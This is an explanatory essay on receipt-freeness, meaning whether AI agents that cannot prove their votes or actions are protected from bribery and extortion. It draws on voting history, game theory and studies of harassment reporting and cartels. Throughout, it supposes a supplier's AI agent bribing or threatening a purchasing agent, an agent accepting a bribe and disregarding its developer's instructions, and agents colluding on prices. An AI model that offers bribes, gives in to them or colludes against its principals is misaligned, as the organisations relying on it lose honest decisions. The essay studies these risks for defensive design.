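# When being unable to prove an action protects AI agents from bribery and coercion

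## What does it mean for an agent to be unable to prove what it did?

A voting system is receipt-free if a voter cannot prove to anyone else how she voted, even if she tries. Cryptographers introduced the idea in 1994 to make votes hard to buy, since a buyer who cannot check a vote has little reason to pay for it. The same property can hold for the choices of AI agents, which companies have begun to use for buying, negotiating and approving. It might protect those agents from bribes and threats, but it might also prevent useful agreements, because an honest partner often wants proof too. No published experiment appears to have tested receipt-freeness directly on AI agents, so conclusions about them rest on inference from voting and from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

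### A purchase decided by seven agents

Suppose a company has seven AI agents vote on whether to buy software from a supplier. Each agent represents a different department: finance, legal, security, engineering, sales, operations and personnel. The purchase goes ahead if at least four agents approve it. Before the vote, the AI agent that handles the supplier's sales writes to the legal department's agent, offering a $1,000 credit on the department's account in return for an approval. The legal department thinks the contract terms are poor, so on the merits its agent should vote to refuse.

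If votes are open, the company publishes a list of who approved and who refused. The supplier's agent checks how the legal department voted and, if the supplier keeps its word, pays the credit only for an approval.

If votes are secret, the company publishes only the count, say five to two. The supplier's agent cannot tell from that count how the legal department's agent voted. The legal agent can therefore vote no and report that it voted yes, and the supplier's agent cannot distinguish this report from a truthful one. A few counts, such as seven to nil, do reveal how the legal agent voted.

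This secrecy does not prevent bribery if an agent can prove how it voted. Suppose the voting software sends each agent a signed confirmation of its vote. The company treats the confirmations as confidential, but the legal agent can still forward its own. The supplier's agent can then make the credit conditional on seeing it, and the bribe works as well as it did with open votes. The confirmation is a *receipt*, meaning any evidence that lets an agent convince someone else of how it acted. A log of a software agent's working steps or a copy of its program might also serve as a receipt.

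### The parties and their dealings

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources defines an AI agent as a software system that uses a large language model to plan and carry out self-directed actions towards goals humans have set. A chatbot answers and then waits for its user. Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents* explains that an agent also acts on other systems, checks the results and changes course when something goes wrong.

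An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses the word in the same sense. In the example, each department is the principal of one voting agent, and the supplier is the principal of the sales agent.

A *coercer* is anyone who tries to steer an agent's choice by payment or threat. *Bribery* is steering by payment, as with the $1,000 credit. *Extortion* is steering by threat. For example, the supplier's agent might instead warn that it will slow down support for software the legal department already uses unless the department's agent approves. A briber has to pay if the target obeys, while an extorter has to carry out the threat if the target refuses.

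*Collusion* is coordination that benefits the agents taking part and defeats the purpose of the system they work in. A successful bribe is a small example, since the supplier and the legal department both gain while the vote stops measuring whether the software is worth buying. The sales and engineering agents would also be colluding if they traded approvals on each other's favourite purchases, even if no one was paid. Hammond and colleagues note that the word has no universal definition, though it usually implies secrecy and a third party who loses.

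A *commitment* binds one's own future action, and it is *verifiable* if the other side can check it. The supplier's offer to pay after an approval is a commitment, and so is a promise to repair a security flaw within thirty days. Hammond and colleagues observe that commitments can back up a threat but can also defend against one, as when a government binds itself never to negotiate with kidnappers.

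### Private, disclosable and unprovable actions

An action is *private* if outsiders cannot see it, though the agent may still be able to prove it to them. An action is *disclosable* if the agent can choose whether to keep it private or prove it. The signed confirmation made the legal agent's vote disclosable. An action is *unprovable* if the agent has no receipt and cannot make one.

The computer scientist Ed Felten drew this distinction for human voters in *Erosion of the Secret Ballot*, a post on Princeton CITP's blog. "Weak secrecy" lets a voter keep her ballot secret, while "strong secrecy" gives her no choice but to keep it secret. Postal voting provides only weak secrecy, because a voter can fill in the ballot while a buyer watches. Davies, in *Rethinking Secret Ballots in the Age of the Internet*, uses the terms "shareable" and "unshareable" for much the same contrast.

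No system can stop the legal agent from claiming that it approved, but under strong secrecy the claim is weak evidence, because an agent that had refused could make it too. Physical evidence is also weak if someone who acted differently could have produced it. A proposed American voting scheme called VOICE would have let voters keep a signed paper copy of their ballot, which they could show to others if they chose. In Benlog's *The Secret Ballot is not Optional* (2006), the voting researcher Ben Adida objected that colleagues might be "gently encouraged" to pin their copies to an office bulletin board, where a missing ballot would give its owner away. Barry Cohen, one of the scheme's designers, replied in the comments that every ballot would also be on the internet without a name, so a voter could download a more popular one and pin that up instead. If Cohen is right, the paper copy can't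 prove how its holder voted, but his reply holds only as long as nothing links a particular copy to a particular voter.

Receipt-freeness means that an agent cannot prove what it did even if it cooperates fully with someone who wants proof. The definition in the survey *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) covers a voter who works with the coercer and departs from the voting procedure to try to create proof. A developer can tell a software agent not to disclose its vote, but an agent that has accepted a bribe may ignore the instruction, and receipt-freeness has to hold in that case too.

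*Coercion resistance* is stronger than a lack of receipts. The coercer can give orders or demand keys during the vote and still cannot tell whether the agent obeyed. *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* (Ali and Murray, 2016) lists three tactics that a lack of receipts does not defeat: keeping the voter from voting, taking over her credentials, and making her vote at random. In the purchasing example, the supplier's agent might demand the legal agent's signing key and cast the vote itself, so it would need no receipt.

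Coercion resistance implies receipt-freeness, which implies ordinary ballot privacy. Jonker, Mauw and Pang (2013) explain in *Privacy and Verifiability in Voting Systems* that receipt-freeness requires ballot privacy because, if outsiders could see the vote, the voter would already have her proof.

Protection from coercion depends on what the target believes as well as what the coercer can know. Felten warned that secrecy protects nobody if everyone "knows" that the party boss can find out. An AI agent that wrongly assumes the supplier can read its vote may give in to a threat the supplier cannot enforce.

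### Two ideas from game theory

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own. The outcome is stable, but it may still be bad for everybody.

The standard illustration is the *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, sets it among computer programmers who each decide whether to open their private disk space to common use. Two players, A and B, choose at the same time. With suitable numbers their payoffs are as follows, A's first:

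| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A withholds** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B shares, A gets 2 by sharing and 3 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets −1 by sharing and 0 by withholding. Withholding is better by 1 in both cases, and the same holds for B, so both withhold and get 0. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, although each player would get 2 if both shared. A promise to share doesn't change this by itself, because a player still gains by breaking it.

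The same table describes the bribe. A is the legal agent, which can approve (the top row) or refuse, and B is the supplier, which can pay (the left column) or keep its money. Both gain if the agent approves and the supplier pays. The agent gains most if it takes the money and refuses, and the supplier gains most if it gets the approval without paying. If neither can make its own move depend on the other's, the bribe fails because the agent refuses and the supplier does not pay.

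That is the right result for the company. But the company does not appear in the table, and you can't tell from the numbers whether a bargain is corrupt or a fair exchange of disk space. Both bargains work if, and only if, the players can rely on each other. A receipt provides only part of what the bribe needs, because the agent must also trust the supplier to pay after the vote.

### Origins

Ancient Greece and Rome had secret ballots, but the modern form dates from 1856, when the Australian colonies adopted it. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026) identifies the uniform ballot paper as the decisive change. Until then, each party could print its own ballots, and their size and style showed everyone how the holder was voting. The problem returned with early cryptographic designs for electronic elections, which gave voters evidence to take away so they could check that their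 votes had counted. *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections* (Tuinstra and Benaloh, 1994) pointed out that voters could show the same evidence to a vote buyer, and presented the first verifiable election protocols meant to leave voters with nothing to show. Ten years later, separate work in game theory took up the opposite task of making promises checkable. Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium among players who each submit a program that can read the others' programs, and showed that it makes cooperation stable even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) suggests that such games can model interactions involving AI agents.

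### Why the question arises now

In a February 2025 report, Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced AI agents as still relatively rare. Companies have since begun to let agents make purchases. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Amazon's marketplace for business software now lets a company give an agent a budget and rules for which purchases still go to a person. Matt Yanchyshyn, the Amazon vice president in charge, said that companies comfortable with the idea could let agents buy some categories of product "100% independently". An executive at the compliance firm Vanta expected people to stay involved in deals of seven figures and above. The decisions that agents make alone will therefore mostly be small and numerous, and nobody is likely to check each one for signs of a bribe.

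The agents on the two sides of a sale usually answer to different organisations. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026), written for Australia's National AI Centre, gives the example of a business's agent placing an order with a supplier's agent, where no one organisation governs both. Gradient Institute distinguishes systems governed by a single organisation, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. The company in the example can choose how its own seven agents vote, but it cannot stop the supplier's agent from offering them bribes, so its best defence may be to make those bribes pointless.

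Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and being able to prove an action affects each differently. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to work together. In one of their experiments, two models trained on different countries' driving rules failed to clear a path for an emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without that training. Proof would help little here, because agents that share a goal have no motive to lie about what they did.

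The report defines conflict as any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could be better for one of them without being worse for another. By this definition, two players who both withhold their disk space are in conflict. The report also cites work by Piatti and colleagues, who had 15 language models manage shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced of those models, which date from 2024 or earlier, kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time. Agents would have more reason to restrain themselves if they could verify that the others were doing the same.

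Collusion is cooperation that people outside the group do not want. After German petrol stations adopted adaptive pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted in a way that amounts to collusion. Petrol stations display their prices publicly, so each algorithm could easily check whether its rival was keeping its price high.

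Hammond and colleagues class extortion as a form of conflict, and to reduce conflict they recommend more trust, more credible commitments and more transparency between agents. But proof of obedience is as useful to an extorter as to a briber, so transparency that provides such proof could also help extorters. Their research directions for problems of commitment and trust include both "mutual simulation and transparency" and "limiting commitment power".

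## Why does a bribe or a threat depend on proof?

A payment influences someone's action only if it depends on that action, so the supplier's agent needs some evidence of how the legal agent voted. A short calculation gives the price of a bribe when that evidence is poor.

### The price of a bribe

Let c be the cost to the legal department of approving a contract with poor terms. After the vote, the supplier's agent sees some signal of how the legal agent voted, such as a forwarded confirmation, a leaked log or a hint in the published count. It pays a bribe b if the signal points to approval. Let p be the chance of such a signal if the legal agent obeys, and q the chance if it refuses.

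An agent that obeys expects pb − c. An agent that refuses, and says that it obeyed, expects qb. If the agent cares only about expected money and trusts the supplier to pay, it obeys when

pb − c ≥ qb, or equivalently b ≥ c/(p − q).

The difference p − q, called the *distinguishing advantage*, is how much more likely the favourable signal is after obedience than after refusal. The supplier pays only when it sees that signal, so the smallest bribe that works costs pc/(p − q) on average.

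Suppose c is 10, in hundreds of dollars, so the $1,000 credit exactly covers it. With open votes, p = 1 and q = 0, so a bribe of 10 is enough and costs the supplier 10. Suppose instead that the votes are secret but a weak hint leaks out, with p = 0.55 and q = 0.45. The bribe then has to be 10/0.1 = 100, and the supplier can expect to pay 0.55 × 100 = 55. Of that 55, only 10 makes up for the bad contract. The other 45 matches what the agent could expect to get by refusing, since the signal might wrongly show that it complied (0.45 × 100). If the sale is worth 30 to the supplier, the vote is no longer worth buying, even if it would decide the outcome.

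When p = q, no bribe is large enough. This holds even if the signal always appears, as in the electronic voting system Selene. After the count, Selene gives each voter a tracking number that identifies their vote in a public list. A voter under pressure can have the system produce a different number, listed next to a vote the buyer wanted. Every voter can therefore show a favourable receipt however they voted, so p and q are both 1 and a buyer gains nothing by paying for receipts.

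That conclusion depends on voters being willing to take the money and vote as they like. Zollinger, Rønne and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligo ut Confido*, tested this on 300 people in Britain with a mock election in which a vote buyer asked each person to vote against their stated opinion. Participants were told they would get 70 pence for sending a tracking number that matched the buyer's request and 30 pence for keeping their own vote. They would earn the most by doing both, but only 54 people did. Confusion was the feeling participants mentioned most often, but many also appealed to integrity, so misunderstanding alone does not explain the low number.

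Global Anticorruption Blog's *Vote Buying* (2023) raises the related concern that people who take money in real elections may feel bound to vote as they were paid to. If the target loses m by breaking its word, it obeys when (p − q)b + m ≥ c. Perfect secrecy makes the first term zero, but the bribe still works if m is at least c. A briber might therefore be able to rely on an AI agent's word instead of a receipt if the agent's developer had trained it always to keep its promises. Such an agent would be safer if it never made the promise.

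### Secrecy and probability

Some definitions in cryptography require that a coercer never know whether he was obeyed, rather than measuring how much he learns. Küsters and Truderung (2018), in *An Epistemic Approach to Coercion-Resistance for Electronic Voting Protocols*, define a system as coercion-resistant if, for every set of instructions a coercer might give, the voter has a counter-strategy that achieves her own goal and never lets the coercer know whether she obeyed. They require this for the same reason as in the incentive model, which is that a coercer who knew could reward or punish her accordingly.

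But "never knows" is a weak requirement. If p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, the coercer may see a favourable signal after refusal or an unfavourable one after obedience, and so is never certain. Yet a bribe of 10/0.98, or about 10.2, would be enough, which is hardly more than with open votes. Küsters and Truderung acknowledge that their definition ignores probabilities and leave a version that includes them to later work. Judging whether a system makes bribery unprofitable requires p and q as well as a proof that both outcomes remain possible.

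### The price of a threat

An extorter threatens a penalty L and inflicts it unless the signal is favourable. An agent that obeys loses c and still faces the penalty with probability 1 − p. An agent that refuses faces it with probability 1 − q. Obeying is at least as good when

c + (1 − p)L ≤ (1 − q)L, or equivalently L ≥ c/(p − q).

The penalty therefore has to be as large as the bribe would have been, which is 10 with open votes and 100 with the weak hint. Schelling (1980) observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that promising more than necessary wastes money, whereas an oversized threat costs nothing if the target complies. A briber needs ten times the money to offer ten times as much, but an extorter who threatens ten times as much may pay nothing extra, because it has no reason to punish a target that it can see has given in.

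This makes small leaks more dangerous when they are used for extortion than for bribery. If the distinguishing advantage is only 0.001, the bribe or penalty has to be 10,000, which is $1 million. Few suppliers would pay that for one department's vote. But a supplier that holds a customer's records might be able to do $1 million of damage by deleting them, at almost no cost to itself.

Poor evidence also hurts targets that obey. With the weak hint, an extorter who carries out the threat punishes 45% of obedient agents. With a penalty of 100, the legal department expects to lose 10 + 45 = 55 if its agent obeys and 55 if it refuses. With open votes, it would lose only 10 if its agent obeyed. Partial secrecy can therefore leave the target worse off than no secrecy if the extorter makes the threat anyway.

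Having to punish even obedient targets may deter an extorter that loses a lot by punishing. A supplier that slows down a customer's support might lose that customer, and with the weak hint it would have to do this to obedient customers 45% of the time. Schelling analysed a similar risk in threats that sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to their size, for example because the message never arrives. Suppose that one threat in five fails in this way, and that the threatener gains 1 if the target complies and loses 5 if it carries out the threat. Threatening certain punishment then yields an average of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, which is worse than making no threat. Now suppose the target gains 1 by defying the threat unpunished and loses 4 if punished. A one-in-four chance of punishment is enough to make it comply, since defiance would bring an average of 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. This milder threat raises the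 threatener's average to 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55. Extorters therefore have reason to moderate their threats when punishing would hurt them, but that reason disappears when they lose little by punishing.

### Different leaks help different coercers

The distinguishing advantage determines the size of the bribe or penalty. The coercer's cost of using it also depends on whether the leak tends to confirm obedience or expose refusal. c is 10 throughout the table.

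| Evidence available to the coercer | p | q | Bribe or penalty needed | Briber's expected outlay | Extorter's chance of punishing an obedient agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open votes | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Weak hint | 0.55 | 0.45 | 100 | 55 | 45% |
| Proof of one approval in 100 | 0.01 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |
| Proof of one refusal in 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Nothing | equal | equal | no amount works | – | – |

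Suppose a software fault gives one approving agent in a hundred a usable confirmation. The briber has to offer 1,000 but pays only one time in a hundred, so its average payment is 10, the same as with open votes. It must still be able to afford the full 1,000, and the target has to believe that it would pay. The same fault would be almost useless to an extorter if punishing took any effort or money, because 99 in a hundred obedient agents would have no proof that they had obeyed.

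Suppose the fault exposes one refusal in a hundred and nothing else. The briber would have to pay 1,000 to every agent that obeyed. The extorter only needs to threaten a loss of 1,000, and never has to punish an agent that obeyed. In an example from Küsters and Truderung, a coercer orders a vote for a certain candidate, and the published count exposes the refusal by showing that the candidate received no votes. They exclude such results from their definition because almost no realistic system could satisfy it otherwise.

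### Even a noisy signal has value

The coercer faces a version of a problem that economists study in employment. An employer wants a worker to make an effort but cannot see it, so has to tie pay to imperfect signs of it. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved that an additional signal can improve such a contract if and only if it carries information about the worker's action beyond what the existing signals provide. This *informativeness principle* holds however noisy the signal is, provided the signal costs nothing to obtain and use.

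For a coercer, "action" means the vote, and the principle has two consequences. First, a leak has some value however noisy it is, unless p = q. Second, that value depends on what the leak adds to the information the coercer already has. If the supplier's agent can already infer the vote from a log, hiding when the legal agent voted may achieve nothing, but if the log leaves some doubt, the time might help to settle it.

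Holmström said that his result does not show how much a signal is worth. It could be worth very little, in which case the bribe, c/(p − q), is too large to be practical. But he also noted that when a check is accurate and penalties can be high, an arbitrarily small chance of checking is enough to control the worker. The row of the table with one exposed refusal in a hundred works the same way. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), discusses a more extreme example from the economist James Mirrlees, in which an employer makes the standard ever more lenient and the punishment for missing it ever harsher. In the limit, the employer loses almost nothing from being unable to see the work. Holmström called the example extremely unrealistic as a description of employment. But extorters do not have to offer terms that a worker would accept in advance, so the limits on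 harsh punishment in a job contract do little to protect their targets.

The lecture also gives a reason not to rely on noise to make bribes expensive. If the worker doesn't mind risk, noise costs the employer nothing, because the worker can in effect rent the business for a fixed fee and keep whatever it earns. A briber could copy this arrangement by asking for a deposit. In the weak-hint example, the legal agent would hand over 45 before the vote, and the supplier's agent would pay it 100 if the signal was favourable. The legal agent would expect 55 − 45 − 10 = 0 from obeying and 45 − 45 = 0 from refusing, so it would be just willing to obey. The supplier's expected net outlay would fall from 55 to 10. The extra 45 in the original calculation therefore arose because the supplier couldn't take money from the agent when the signal was bad. A company that relied on noisy votes would have to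 prevent its voting agents from staking money on the outcome, though an agent might not trust a briber with a deposit anyway.

### Why secrecy must be compulsory

A company might try weak secrecy as a compromise, where every agent receives a confirmation and may keep it private. An agent that does not want to reveal its vote can say nothing, but its silence is informative when other agents have a reason to reveal theirs.

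*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses boxes of apples to show why a buyer should assume the worst when a seller stays silent. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may keep quiet but cannot lie. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Each seller with more apples has a reason to say so to avoid being mistaken for one with fewer, until only sellers with empty boxes stay silent. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

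The same happens with an optional secret ballot. The supplier's agent offers to pay anyone who shows a confirmation of an approval, and agents that approved show theirs. An agent that stays silent gives up the money, so it most likely refused to approve. It can't hide among agents that approved but value their privacy, because those agents show their confirmations to get paid. If the supplier's agent makes a threat instead, agents that obeyed show their confirmations to avoid punishment. Either way, p is 1 and q is 0, as with open votes, even though nobody was forced to reveal anything.

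A rule against asking for confirmations would not solve the problem. CITP Blog's *Soft Coercion and the Secret Ballot* describes a hypothetical Big Johnny, a powerful man who is the subject of disturbing rumours and is known to want the mayor re-elected. If voters had receipts, nervous ones could show him theirs without being threatened or even asked, and the others would then have to consider how it would look if they didn't.

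Schelling saw that being able to prove a vote can therefore harm the voter. He wrote that the voter is protected by "not alone the secrecy, but the mandatory secrecy". A voter who can sell a vote can also surrender it under threat, and there may be no limit to the violence an extorter can threaten, because the extorter does not expect to carry it out. If voters cannot prove how they voted, an extorter has no reason to threaten them, because both sides know that any punishment would be unrelated to the vote. Schelling compared this with a former English law that made it a grave offence to buy off pirates on the coast. Such a law looks cruel to the victims, but pirates have less reason to threaten people who cannot pay.

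Unravelling happens only if the proof is easy to provide and hard to fake, and the receiver knows that the sender could have provided it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that the argument fails when the receiver is unsure what the sender knows. Something similar would happen if the voting software sent confirmations to a random half of the agents and the supplier could not tell which. The supplier could not be sure that a silent agent had disobeyed, since an obedient agent might have no confirmation to show.

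That would do little to protect against bribery, however. With p = 0.5 and q = 0, the supplier needs to offer 20 but pays it only half the time, so its expected cost is still 10. It pays only for proof, so it doesn't need to interpret a lack of proof. An extorter would have more difficulty, because it would punish half of the agents that obeyed. To make both bribes and threats pointless, the system has to deny receipts to every agent, including those that want one.

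### What else may need proving

So far the calculation has taken for granted that the coercer will do as it says. In practice a bribe or a threat may turn on proof of any of four things:

- the target's obedience
- the briber's promise to pay
- the extorter's threat
- the target's resolve to refuse

Receipt-freeness removes only proof of obedience, and it works only for actions that the coercer cannot observe directly. An extorter that demands money knows the target has obeyed as soon as the money arrives.

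The supplier's agent pays after the vote, when it already has what it wanted, so the bribe depends on its promise to pay. Courts do not usually enforce bribes, and Schelling noted that governments have long discouraged gambling and illegal trade by refusing to enforce the contracts. But this gives power to anyone else who can enforce them. He cites an account of the garment trade in which a price-fixing organisation paid racketeers to punish price-cutters with explosions. He also describes a club in a New York suburb whose members carried identity cards. A member stopped by the police would show the card and pay a bribe, and the officer could then be confident that the member would keep quiet. Among software agents, a program that released a payment automatically could provide similar assurance. The program would still need a condition to check. In a receipt-free vote it could not check how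 an individual voted, but it could tie the payment to the published result.

An extorter has to convince the target that it can inflict the penalty and that it will, and words may not be enough. Schelling observes that a person can show that he has a loaded gun but cannot prove it by saying so. A receipt-free voting system prevents the supplier's agent from linking the penalty to the vote, but it does not prevent the agent from proving that it controls the legal department's records or showing that its program will delete them under certain conditions.

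Finally, the target may want to prove that it will refuse. In Schelling's example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes a binding bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows the bet to the seller. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so the seller can see that holding out for more is useless. The legal department could likewise try binding its agent to reject any contract whose supplier had offered the agent a private credit, and showing suppliers that it had done so. This defence requires the agent to prove something about its future conduct. A system that prevented the agent from proving anything would stop it from showing a briber that it had done what the briber wanted, but would also stop it from showing that bribing it was pointless.

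## What happened when people could no longer prove what they did?

In 1958 Chile made its ballot effectively secret, and landlords could no longer watch how their workers voted. The elections before and after that change are among the best evidence of what happens when a coercer can no longer check whether people obeyed. Studies of workplace complaints and price-fixing cover the same loss of proof in other settings, with more mixed results.

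### Landlords and farm workers in Chile

Until 1958 each Chilean party issued its own ballot papers, so a voter had to ask for the Socialist paper to vote Socialist. Large landowners registered the permanent workers who lived on their estates (*inquilinos*), taught them to sign their names so that they would pass as literate, and went with them to the polls. The practice was so open that landowners' lawyers could cite a result the landowners didn't want as a sign of fraud.

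*Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) explains why the workers obeyed. Landlords could not observe how hard each person worked, so they made the job better than the alternatives, which gave workers something to lose. Landlords could then use the threat of dismissal to control votes as well as effort. They could also supply votes cheaply, because they did not have to compensate each worker in full for voting against his own views, so parties had reason to deal with landlords instead of buying votes one at a time.

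The 1958 law replaced the parties' own ballots with one official ballot that listed every party. Baland and Robinson compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 of Chile's 295 municipalities. The right-wing parties' share of the vote fell by 30.3 percentage points where inquilinos were more common than in the median municipality, and by 16.2 points where they were scarcer. In the province of Colchagua, a stronghold of the landed elite, their share fell from 70.2% to 22.5%.

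The 14.1-point difference between the two groups is a rough estimate of the control landlords lost. A nationwide swing against the right would have affected both groups, so it cannot explain the difference by itself. In 1957 the right did better where inquilinos made up more of the electorate, and by 1965 that pattern had disappeared. But during those eight years the new Christian Democratic party was also winning rural voters, and the electorate was growing. The estimates also become less certain when Baland and Robinson allow each province its own trend, and their results for the 1961 election are weaker.

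Land prices also suggest that the votes had been valuable. In *Land and Politics*, Bellemare quotes a follow-up study that found the reform lowered land prices by about 26% where these ties between landlords and workers were strongest. If the estimate is right, estate buyers had been paying partly for the workers' votes.

The landlords kept their power to dismiss people. Baland and Robinson point out that an employer can still use the threat of dismissal to control any political activity it can see, such as joining a union or a demonstration.

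### Secret in law, visible in practice

In other countries, ballots were secret in law long before voters lost the means to prove their choice. *An Introduction to Special Issue* (Teorell, Ziblatt and Lehoucq, 2016) gives several examples. France wrote the secret vote into its constitution in 1848, but parties kept handing out ballots in coloured envelopes and marking or numbering the papers. In Germany after 1871, the chairman of the polling station, rather than the voter, put each ballot into the urn, which gave him many chances to find out how people had voted. Germany required standard envelopes in 1903 and standard urns only in 1913. The shape of the urn mattered because ballots in a small one could stay in the order people had voted.

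Reformers had to close each of these channels separately. A law that closed one might make little difference if party agents could still use another, so a study that measures change from the date of that law may understate the effect of full secrecy.

### Paying people to stay at home

A secret ballot usually hides how people voted but not whether they voted. *Negative Vote Buying and the Secret Ballot* (Morgan and Vardy, 2012) models how a vote buyer would respond. Under open voting, paying an opponent to abstain is never the best strategy, because changing the opponent's vote moves the margin by two, while keeping the opponent at home moves it by only one. Under secret voting, the buyer can no longer pay for how people vote and instead pays lukewarm supporters to turn up and lukewarm opponents to stay away. In the model, this can result in more vote buying than under open voting.

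That result is theoretical, but some historical cases fit it. Cox and Kousser (1981), in *Turnout and Rural Corruption*, searched newspapers in New York State, which introduced the secret ballot in 1890, and found reports of parties paying expected opponents to stay at home. This tactic would have been harder to use in Chile, because the law required all registered voters to vote.

Researchers have also used turnout as an indirect measure of vote buying. If some people voted mainly because they hoped for a bribe, turnout should fall when bribes stop. Aidt and Jensen (2015), in *From Open to Secret Ballot*, examined 1,408 observations from elections for governor in 48 American states between 1870 and 1950. Turnout was 5.6 percentage points lower under the secret ballot, though the result is significant only at the 10% level. The fall was smaller in states with higher incomes, more schooling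 or larger urban populations, which Aidt and Jensen take as a sign that vote buying there had already declined. They also compared 65 British constituencies before and after the reform of 1872, where the overall fall was not statistically significant.

*Reevaluating the Vote Market Hypothesis* (2015) covers American elections for governor from 1870 to 1910. It finds that turnout fell in states whose new secret ballots grouped candidates by office, but not in states whose secret ballots grouped them by party. The drop may therefore have had more to do with the layout of the ballot than with the end of bribes.

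Aidt and Jensen mainly argue that causation also ran the other way. As people became richer, their votes cost more, and as they moved to cities, landlords and employers found them harder to watch. Vote buying became less profitable, so the politicians who had relied on it resisted the secret ballot less. If they are right, some of the decline in bribery after such reforms would have happened anyway. The Chilean evidence is less open to this objection than the turnout figures, because it compares places where landlords had more and less control before the same reform.

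### Complaints that cannot be traced

A worker who reports a supervisor faces much the same danger as a voter who defies a landlord. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) analyses how an employer's response can reveal even a confidential complaint. If the employer investigates only after a complaint, the supervisor can tell from any investigation that someone has complained. The supervisor can then deter complaints by threatening to retaliate whenever an investigation begins.

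Their solution is to make the employer's actions reveal less about whether anyone complained. The employer sometimes investigates when nobody has complained, and does not act on every complaint. They suggest that an employer should first get people to complain and then step up enforcement, without changing how much each investigation reveals. For example, it might start by investigating 20% of cases with a complaint and 10% of cases without one, and later raise these figures to 60% and 30%. At both stages, an investigation would be twice as likely with a complaint as without one.

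A field experiment in Bangladesh added noise to the complaint records instead. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues worked with a large clothing manufacturer that wanted to know how common harassment was. According to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, they surveyed 2,245 workers by telephone and assigned them at random to nine groups, each with a different combination of survey techniques. Some workers answered direct questions about their supervisor, while for others the survey used *hard garbling*, which automatically records a random share of "no" answers as "yes". A worker who reported harassment could then say that they had answered "no" and the computer had changed it.

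Boudreau and colleagues found that hard garbling raised reports of physical harassment by 290%, from 1.5% of workers to nearly 6%. Reports of sexual harassment rose by 271% from 1.8%, and those of threatening behaviour by 45% from 9.9%. Neither spending time building rapport with workers nor removing the information about which team they belonged to increased reporting. The experiment did not test whether supervisors retaliated less.

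The employer can still learn the overall complaint rate because it knows how much noise the survey added. Suppose 60 workers in 1,000 complain and the survey turns 20% of the other 940 answers into complaints. The records will show 60 + 188 = 248 complaints, or 24.8%. The employer can then calculate the true rate, (0.248 − 0.2)/0.8 = 6%, without knowing which complaints are real.

In the incentive model of the previous section, this noise protects workers less than it appears to. Every worker who complains is recorded as complaining, as are 20% of those who keep quiet, so the distinguishing advantage is 0.8. A supervisor who could see the records would need a threat only 25% larger than with no noise. The main deterrent is that punishing workers who kept quiet would hurt the supervisor, and they would make up 188 of the 248 workers recorded as complaining. It might not hurt an automated extorter,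 so the Bangladeshi result may not carry over to one.

One drawback of reports that nobody can prove is that honest accusers find it harder to be believed. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, show that heavy punishment can make this worse. In their model, when the punishment for a conviction far outweighs what the abuser gains from the abuse, each victim becomes more willing to report if others are likely to report. Reports then depend on what victims expect of each other as well as on what happened to them. They can become almost uninformative, and abuse becomes likely. One remedy the paper proposes is a lighter punishment.

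### Two ways that information affects a cartel

A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to keep prices high. Its members are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each can gain by secretly offering discounts. Published prices make this cheating easy to spot, as with the German petrol stations.

The Danish competition authority seems to have helped firms in this way by accident. Producers of ready-mixed concrete were giving customers secret discounts, which the authority took as a sign of weak competition. In 1993 it decided to publish the prices individual firms actually charged for two grades of concrete in three regions, hoping this would make them compete. Average prices of those grades rose by 15–20% within a year. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination*, concluded that neither an economic upturn nor a shortage of capacity explained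 much of the increase. They think it more likely that publication let the firms compete less fiercely, though this is a single case.

Some cartels have nevertheless tried to limit what their members know about each other. *Information exchange in cartels* mentions one that stopped exchanging each firm's sales figures and shared only the total. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) shows that sharing less can increase a cartel's profits, because better information also helps a member find the most profitable moment to cheat.

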